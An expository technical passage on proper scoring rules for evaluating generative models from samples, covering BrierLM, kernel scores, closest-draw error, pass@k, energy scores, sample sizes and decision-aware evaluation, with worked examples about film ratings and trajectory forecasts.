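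*Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (Jiang, Zang and Yu, 2026) applies the Brier score to a model that gradually turns random noise into text. Such models represent each token by a vector called an embedding, and some are trained with squared error on these vectors, which brings back the problem of the hedger. If the embeddings of four words lie at the corners of a square, an even split between two opposite corners has the same average as an even split between the other two. Squared error on the average can't distinguish these predictions, even though they have no words in common, but the Brier score on the token probabilities can.

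On a large collection of web text, the Brier-trained model had a generative perplexity of 34.9, compared with 43.7 after squared-error training and about 53 after logarithmic training. Generative perplexity measures how predictable a model's own writing is to another language model. It is not a proper score, since a model could do well by repeating one very ordinary sentence. Jiang and colleagues also estimated an upper bound on perplexity for real text, which was lowest after logarithmic training, at 38.4, compared with 41.6 for the Brier-trained model. Training with the Brier score made the writing more predictable, but these figures don't show that it brought the model closer to the distribution of human text.

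### Scoring text from two draws

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes CALM, a model that compresses several tokens into one vector, samples the next vector and decodes it into tokens. This takes fewer steps than generating one token at a time, but perplexity cannot be computed because the model has no readable token probabilities. Shao, Li and colleagues therefore estimated the Brier score from samples alone.

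They use the version in which higher is better:

Brier(P, y) = 2P(y) − Σ P(x)².

This is one minus the usual Brier score. P(y) is the chance that a draw matches the reference y, the text that a person actually wrote. The sum is the chance that two independent draws match each other. With draws x₁ and x₂, an unbiased estimate is therefore

1{x₁ = y} + 1{x₂ = y} − 1{x₁ = x₂},

where each term is one if the two texts are identical and zero if they aren't. The estimate counts the draws' matches with the reference and subtracts one if the draws match each other.

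Suppose the next viewer in the evenly split film audience answers 2:

| The two draws | Matches with the reference | Match between the draws | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 8, in either order | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 and 8 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 and 5 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The faithful sampler produces two 2s a quarter of the time, one of each half of the time, and two 8s a quarter of the time. When the viewer answers 2, its average score is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, and by symmetry the average is the same when the viewer answers 8. The committed model always answers 2, so it scores 1 with half of the audience and −1 with the other half, an average of 0. The hedger scores −1 every time. Without subtracting the match between the draws, the sampler and the committed model would tie at 1.

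For running text, CALM's developers give the model the true text up to some point and compare what it writes next with the true continuation. If they checked only the next token, they would miss mistakes in the rest of each compressed group. They therefore also treat the next two, three and four tokens as single outcomes, which must match in full. BrierLM, their combined score, is 100 times the geometric mean of the four results:

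BrierLM = 100 × (B₁ × B₂ × B₃ × B₄)^¼,

where Bₙ is the average Brier score for n tokens. If the four averages were 0.30, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.04, BrierLM would be about 11. The geometric mean stops the easier one-token test from dominating the result, but it makes sense only if all four averages are positive. The hedger's −1 on four separate tests would multiply out to 1 and give it a perfect BrierLM of 100.

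Shao and colleagues checked BrierLM on ordinary language models, for which they could also calculate the cross-entropy, the average logarithmic score per token. Across models of different sizes and at different stages of training, the correlation between the two measures was −0.966, and the correlation between their rankings was −0.991. Both correlations are negative because a higher BrierLM is better, while a lower cross-entropy is better.

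This is good evidence that BrierLM can track ordinary progress in training, but weaker evidence that it could replace perplexity for comparing closely matched models, since almost any sensible measure improves as a model trains for longer. The two kinds of score can also move in opposite directions. In the 2024 translation experiment, final training with the Brier score improved that score but made the logarithmic score worse. Two models with the same BrierLM could therefore give rare words quite different probabilities.

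BrierLM is still useful when the alternative is only an approximation, such as the upper bound on perplexity for models that turn noise into text. It can also compare those models with ordinary ones on the same scale, because it requires only samples.

### Why exact matches fail for long answers

Two draws of a long answer are almost never identical. Suppose two draws that have matched so far have a 50% chance of matching on the next token. Their chance of being identical is then about 6% after four tokens, one in a million after 20 and less than one in 10³⁰ after 100. Matches with the reference become just as rare, so nearly every estimate is exactly zero.

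The score is still strictly proper in theory, but in practice it can detect little except repetition. With 20-token answers, a faithful sampler has an expected score of about 0.000001. A model that writes random nonsense gets 0 because its outputs never match anything, so no realistic number of prompts could separate the two. A model that writes the same excellent paragraph every time gets close to −1, because its draws always match each other and almost never match the reference.

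BrierLM avoids this by stopping after four tokens and starting each test from the true text, so it measures how well a model continues human writing over a few words. It doesn't test whether the model's complete answers to a question vary as people's answers do, and a model that goes off topic after its own first sentence could still score well.

Grouping answers by meaning makes matches common again. If the evaluator sorts reviews into positive and negative, the two-draw estimate works exactly as it did for ratings of 2 and 8. But the sorting has to be consistent. Suppose half of the audience writes "I loved it" and half writes "I hated it", and a lenient judge counts "It had its moments" as equivalent to either. A model that always writes "It had its moments" scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 every time, while the faithful sampler averages only 0.5, so the score again rewards hedging, this time through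 vague wording.

This happens because the judge matches the vague review with two others that it does not match with each other. This violates the condition that a kernel be positive definite. With weights of ½ for "I loved it", −1 for "It had its moments" and ½ for "I hated it", the sum in that condition is −½. The problem disappears if every review belongs to exactly one group, because the vague review then matches at most one of the two opinions.

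### Scoring similarity instead of exact matches

Kernel scores replace the yes-or-no match with a degree of similarity. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, and a kernel k measures how similar two vectors are. The two-draw estimate becomes

k(x₁, y) + k(x₂, y) − k(x₁, x₂).

When k is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, this is the estimate used for CALM. With a graded similarity, every pair of answers provides some information, even if no two are identical.

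Suppose the similarity between two reviews with the same opinion but different wording is 0.8, while a positive and a negative review have a similarity of 0.2. A lukewarm review has a similarity of 0.55 to either kind and 0.8 to other lukewarm reviews. If half of the audience is positive and half is negative, three models that all vary their wording get these results:

| Model | Average similarity to the reference | Average similarity between draws | Expected score |
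|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative, half each | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always lukewarm | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Always positive | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

A benchmark that compared one draw with one reference by similarity would rank the lukewarm model first, because its review is fairly close to everybody's. Squared error gives a rating of 5 the same advantage. Subtracting the similarity between a model's own draws removes this advantage, so the faithful sampler scores higher.

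The result depends heavily on the embedding. Some embeddings might place a positive and a negative review of the same film close together because both discuss the same actors and scenes. If the reviews' similarity were 0.78 instead of 0.2, the faithful sampler would score 0.79 and the always-positive model 0.78. The ranking would still be right, but the difference would shrink from 0.30 to 0.01. If an embedding gave two different texts the same vector, no kernel could distinguish them. A kernel score can therefore be strictly proper for distributions of vectors without being strictly proper for distributions of texts.

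Shao and colleagues had a similar objection to the loss they used to train CALM. This loss is an energy score that compares eight draws with the target in the space of compressed vectors. They rejected it for evaluation because its size depends on the space that their compression program has learned, so a model with a different compression program would produce numbers on a different scale. Using one fixed embedding for every model makes the scores comparable, but somebody has to choose the embedding, and that choice determines which differences between texts count.

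*Open CDLM* (2026), a benchmark for language models that generate text through continuous vectors, takes this approach. Its Kernel Text Discrepancy compares a set of generated texts with a set of real ones. It represents each text by a language model's internal states as it processes the text, including a summary of how those states vary within the text. A Gaussian kernel measures the similarity between texts, with its width set by the typical distance between texts in a separate collection. The benchmark fixes these choices for all systems in a comparison.

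The measure is an unbiased estimate of the squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which is the squared distance between two distributions' means in the kernel's space. Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, notes that MMD needs several draws from the target and so isn't strictly a scoring rule. For a given target, though, it differs from the kernel score only by a constant, up to scale, so the two rank models the same way. Unlike MMD, a kernel score needs only one reference for each prompt.

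Comparing whole collections can't show whether a model gives the right range of answers to a particular prompt. A model could write positive reviews of films that people hated and negative reviews of films they loved, and the collection might still look realistic. *Open CDLM* also cautions that matching a collection of real texts can differ from writing what readers prefer. If the real texts include poor writing, a model that avoids it will match them less closely.

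Gruber used kernel scores to evaluate generated images, audio and text, and developed an uncertainty estimate for language models that outperformed the leading alternatives. This supports the idea that similarity between texts is informative. But an uncertainty estimate is meant to show how far to trust a model's answer, and it could predict a model's mistakes well even if the model's opinions don't vary as people's do.

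Much less evidence exists on the film-review task, in which an evaluator scores several complete answers to one prompt against what different people wrote. The faithful sampler provably has the best expected score, but with an ordinary embedding the differences may be too small to measure.

Evaluators can test an embedding for this before they use it. They collect many people's answers to the same prompts, keep some as references and score the rest as if a model had written them. They then replace the scored answers that express a minority opinion with more answers that express the majority opinion, and score the set again. If the score barely changes, the embedding is a poor choice for that benchmark, because a model could leave out the minority opinion and score almost as well.

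## What can still go wrong when several draws are scored?

Many tests of trajectory forecasts, which predict the paths of pedestrians or cars, take several predictions from a model and score only the closest one. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (2026) gives as a common example the distance from the real endpoint of a path to the closest predicted endpoint.

On a question with two possible answers, a model loses points under this rule only if all N draws are wrong. Suppose 70% of viewers answer 2 and 30% answer 8, and the model answers 2 with probability p. Its expected error is

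6 × [0.7(1 − p)^N + 0.3p^N],

which is lowest when

p/(1 − p) = (0.7/0.3)^(1/(N − 1)).

| Number of draws | Best probability of answering 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 6 | 54% |
| 20 | 51% |

With six draws, the faithful sampler almost always produces at least one 2 but produces no 8 about 12% of the time, so it would do better to draw 8 more often and 2 less often. It misses the viewer's answer 3.6% of the time, while a model that draws 2s and 8s in a 54/46 split misses it 1.4% of the time.

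Scoring the closest of two draws is safe only when there are two possible answers, as in this question, because the closest-of-two error is then the same as the fair CRPS. If three answers are equally far apart and have true probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the best model under this rule gives them probabilities of about 61%, 35% and 3%.

Thiede and Brahma (2019) showed in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction* that, for continuous outcomes and many draws, the best-scoring density is roughly proportional to the square root of the true one. For a bell curve, this makes the standard deviation 1.41 times its true value, and their experiment with 256 draws agreed. They state the theorem for any number of dimensions, but the distortion probably shrinks as answers get longer. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) derive a limit for bell curves under squared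 error in *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*. For an answer with D values, the best-scoring standard deviation is √(1 + 2/D) times the true one, which is 1.73 times for one value and 1.10 times for ten. With too few draws to cover the possible paths, the best-scoring model can instead be too narrow.

Shahroudi, Lepson and Kull (2024), in *Evaluation of Trajectory Distribution Predictions with Energy Score*, proved that this family of metrics is not strictly proper and proposed the energy score instead. They compared the two on five sets of pedestrian data, using three models and three ways of sampling from each. These are some of the averages, with lower values better in both columns:

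| Model and sampling method | Closest-draw error | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| STGCNN, random draws | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| STGCNN, draws chosen by a network | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| SGCN, evenly spread draws | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| SGCN, draws chosen by a network | 0.21 | 0.76 |

Letting a network choose STGCNN's draws cut the closest-draw error by 38% but the energy score by only 2%. For SGCN, the network's closest-draw error was clearly lower than that of evenly spread draws, but their energy scores tied on average, and the evenly spread draws had the better energy score on three of the five datasets. The energy scores also need some caution, because neither method produces independent draws.

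Closest-draw error also depends heavily on the number of draws. In a simulation from Shahroudi and Kull's *Distribution-aware Evaluation of Multimodal Trajectory Predictions with Energy Score*, a correct model's closest-draw error at the final step fell from 2.0 to 0.4 as the draws increased from 50 to 300, while its energy score fell only from 10.7 to 10.5. With 300 draws, a model with too little variation had a closest-draw error of 0.8, lower than the correct model's 1.1 with 100 draws. Some newer benchmarks avoid this problem. *MoveBench* (2026), which tests forecasts of animal movements, uses the energy score as its main criterion.

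### When one success is enough

Benchmarks for code and mathematics often report pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If c out of n attempts succeed, the usual unbiased estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With three successes in ten attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.92.

Like the closest-draw error, pass@k rewards coverage. This is appropriate if the user can easily recognise a success, for example by running a program's tests or checking a proof by computer. Suppose a request for a program has two possible meanings, with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the user will recognise the right program on sight. With six independent attempts, choosing between the meanings with probabilities of 54% and 46% on each attempt serves this user better than matching the 70/30 probabilities. Deliberately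 writing one program for each meaning would be better still.

Without such a check, pass@k can be misleading. A model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts has a pass@20 of 88%, but a user who picks one of its answers at random will get a correct one only 10% of the time. Coverage is also the wrong goal for simulating an audience. A studio that used the 54/46 model would expect 46% of viewers to answer 8, when only 30% do.

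### How many prompts does a comparison need?

A strictly proper score favors the better model on average, but a benchmark may be too small to show the difference. Suppose the audience is evenly split on every question, and we want to distinguish the faithful sampler from a model that answers 2 with probability 60%. We ask one viewer per prompt and score each model with the two-draw Brier estimate, where higher is better. With only two possible answers, the estimate is −1 if both draws are wrong and 1 otherwise.

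The sampler's average score is 0.5, as before, so its variance is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. For the other model, the chance that both are wrong is

½ × 0.4² + ½ × 0.6² = 0.26.

Its average score is therefore 0.48 and its variance is 1 − 0.48² = 0.77. The expected gap is only 0.02. The two models' scores are uncorrelated even when we use the same viewers, so the standard error of the gap over n prompts is √(1.52/n). Setting the gap equal to 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance, gives

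n = 1.52 × (1.96/0.02)² ≈ 14,600.

If we know the probabilities exactly, the sampler always scores 0.5. The 60/40 model scores 0.68 when the viewer answers 2 and 0.28 when the viewer answers 8, which gives a variance of 0.04. We then need only 0.04 × (1.96/0.02)², or about 380 prompts, by the same formula.

More draws per prompt close most of the difference:

| Draws per prompt from each model | Prompts needed | Total draws from each model |
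|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14,600 | 29,200 |
| 5 | 4,700 | 23,400 |
| 10 | 2,400 | 24,100 |
| 100 | 580 | 57,700 |
| Exact probabilities | 380 | none |

Five or ten draws are therefore better than two here, even if only the draws take resources. If each outcome requires recruiting a person, a hundred draws may be worthwhile.

These numbers are also optimistic, because when the expected gap is 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap reaches that threshold only about half the time. Detecting the difference 80% of the time takes about twice as many prompts, or 30,000 with two draws and 780 with exact probabilities. Smaller mistakes take many more prompts to detect. For a 55/45 model, an expected gap of 1.96 standard errors takes about 231,000 prompts with two draws and 1,500 with exact probabilities.

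### Wrong dependence between the parts of an answer

Suppose each viewer rates two films, and half of them give both films a 2 while the other half give both an 8. As with the independently forecast storms, a model that draws the two ratings independently still gets the best possible expected CRPS on each film. Its energy score for the pair is worse, though, at 2.56 compared with 2.12 for the faithful sampler.

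Shahroudi and colleagues built a similar example in which two forecasts differ only in how they pair positions at one time with positions at the next. Scoring each time separately and averaging the results gave both forecasts 0.250, while the joint energy score was 0.297 for one and 0.703 for the other.

Weaker dependence has much less effect on the energy score. Suppose two quantities each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. A model that gets both curves right but treats the quantities as independent has an expected energy score only 0.9% worse than the best possible (0.879 against 0.871). A model with the right correlation but 18% too little spread scores equally badly. When every model in a benchmark has some faults, a modest improvement in spread could therefore outweigh a complete failure to represent dependence.

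Zhou and colleagues also describe the energy score as less sensitive to dependence over time, citing work by Scheuerer and Hamill from 2015. They add the variogram score, which looks at the differences between the parts of an answer. For two parts, a common version is

(|y₁ − y₂|^½ − E|X₁ − X₂|^½)²,

where y₁ and y₂ are the outcomes and X₁ and X₂ are the parts of one draw. For longer answers, the score adds this up over all pairs of parts. In the bell-curve example, ignoring the correlation makes it 20% worse. But adding 3 to every rating leaves all the differences unchanged, so the variogram score can't replace the energy score.

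A mistake that produces only a small percentage gap in scores can still be easy to detect, because the noise may be small too. If the evaluator knew both models' distributions exactly, the gap in this example would reach 1.96 standard errors after roughly 60 outcomes with the energy score and 77 with the variogram score. With only two draws per outcome, it would take tens of thousands of outcomes with the energy score. Apart from its effect on rankings, the energy score's weakness here therefore comes largely from having too few draws.

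A model can also be inadequate even when the score is right. Zhou and colleagues fitted two models of how drivers follow the car in front and tested them on repeated journeys by 11 drivers. Among the methods that needed only simulated runs, fitting by the energy score gave the best predictions of new data, but both models' predicted ranges were still too narrow, and they missed disturbances that lasted for some time.

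### Draws that depend on each other

The parts of a single draw can depend on each other, as successive positions on a path do. *Score-Based Stochastic Closure Modeling via Offline Indirect Learning and Online Data Assimilation* (2026) points out that the energy-score estimate requires independence only between simulated paths.

Besides independence, fair scores require the draws to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Roberts calculated how far a joint correction to a weather ensemble can distort the fair CRPS. The correction moves each member x to

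b × x̄ + c × (x − x̄),

where x̄ is the ensemble mean. Every corrected member then depends on all the others. In the example, the original forecasts are already faithful, so the right values are b = 1 and c = 1. With three members, however, the fair CRPS is best at b = 0.75 and c = 2.37. The expected score appears to improve by 21%, from 0.564 to 0.446, while the forecasts become far too spread out, with 2.25 times the variance of the real weather. With ten members, the false gain is 1.5% and the variance is 1.14 times the real one.

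The plug-in CRPS doesn't solve the problem, because with three members it favours a correction that reduces the variance to 69% of the real value. Roberts changed the correction instead. An existing neural network shared information between ensemble members, so Roberts built one that corrects each member separately and finds patterns across forecast times. On ECMWF's weekly temperature forecasts, it reduced bias and kept or improved reliability, whether trained on three members or nine.

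We can infer that a list of answers requested in one reply has the same problem, though Roberts didn't study language models. The model generates each answer with the earlier ones in its context, so it can balance the list. Suppose it always lists five 2s and five 8s. For the evenly split audience, this list has a fair CRPS of 1.33, compared with 1.5 for ten independent draws from the faithful sampler. If the true split is 60/40, the balanced list still scores 1.33, which is better than the faithful sampler's 1.44.

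Dependence between draws could also make a good model score badly. If a model picks 2 or 8 at random and then repeats it ten times, its answers have the right distribution across many replies, but its fair CRPS is 3, as bad as the hedger's.

Separate requests avoid both problems. If the product requires lists, the evaluator can treat each list as a stated distribution and apply the plug-in score to its proportions. The balanced list then scores 1.5 for the even audience, which is the correct value for a stated 50/50 split.

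### Better scores and better decisions

A model with a better score can still lead to a worse decision. Suppose a cinema should add a second screening if more than 25% of viewers will answer 8, and the true share is 30%. One model predicts 24% and another predicts 45%. The first has a better expected Brier score, but only the second leads the cinema to add the screening.

The true distribution would lead to the best decision for any costs, so this conflict arises only between imperfect models. *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* explains that the cost of acting on a forecast is itself a proper score, although usually not a strictly proper one, because different forecasts can lead to the same action. Conversely, every proper score corresponds to the cost of some decision. A benchmark's designers therefore favour certain decisions when they choose a score, even if they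 have no user in mind.

The paper tests this on simulated outcomes that form two clusters, one of them harmful. Overall, 40% of outcomes fall in the harmful cluster, but the share varies with the situation. The user must decide how much to spend on protection. A diffusion model trained only on the energy score gave the harmful cluster too little probability and missed changes in the best level of protection. Adding the cost of the resulting decisions to the training loss corrected much of this. Training on that cost alone still gave reasonable decisions, but made the rest of the predicted distribution unrealistic. In a test on wind power, the combined loss helped most in the rare, expensive cases.

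*LLM-SAA* (Baek, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines decisions based on language models' answers. In one experiment, the models ranked ten kinds of sushi as Japanese customers might, and an algorithm used the rankings to choose a menu. Separate draws from GPT-4o and random rankings both had a Wasserstein distance of 0.23 from 600 real customers' rankings. But when the menu had room for two equally sized items, menus based on GPT-4o's rankings achieved 96% of the best possible customer satisfaction, compared with 71% for those based on random rankings.

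Another experiment used simulated bids to set prices for cocoa products in the Philippines. It also compared separate requests with batches of 25 bids in one reply:

| Model | Distance, separate | Distance, batch | Worst-case profit, separate | Worst-case profit, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 85% | 70% |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.6 | 11.5 | 82% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.3 | 9.3 | 80% | 72% |
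| Mistral Large 3 | 17.2 | 17.3 | 82% | 63% |

Profit here means the share of the best possible profit, measured at the product cost between 0 and 32 pesos where that share is lowest. The batches were closer to the real bids for three of the four models, but separate requests gave better worst-case profits for all four. Baek and colleagues attribute much of the models' success to round numbers. People often bid amounts ending in 0 or 5, so a seller loses many customers by charging slightly more than such an amount. A model that reproduces these amounts can help a seller set a good price even if it gets their frequencies wrong.

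The results also depended on the costs. GPT-4o's separate bids gave a better worst-case profit than five real bids (85% against 74%), although the five real bids were closer to the full distribution. But when costs ranged up to 100 pesos, the five real bids gave a better average profit, 70% of the best possible against GPT-4o's 61%. At high costs, only a narrow range of prices is profitable, so the seller needs to know how many customers would pay the highest prices.
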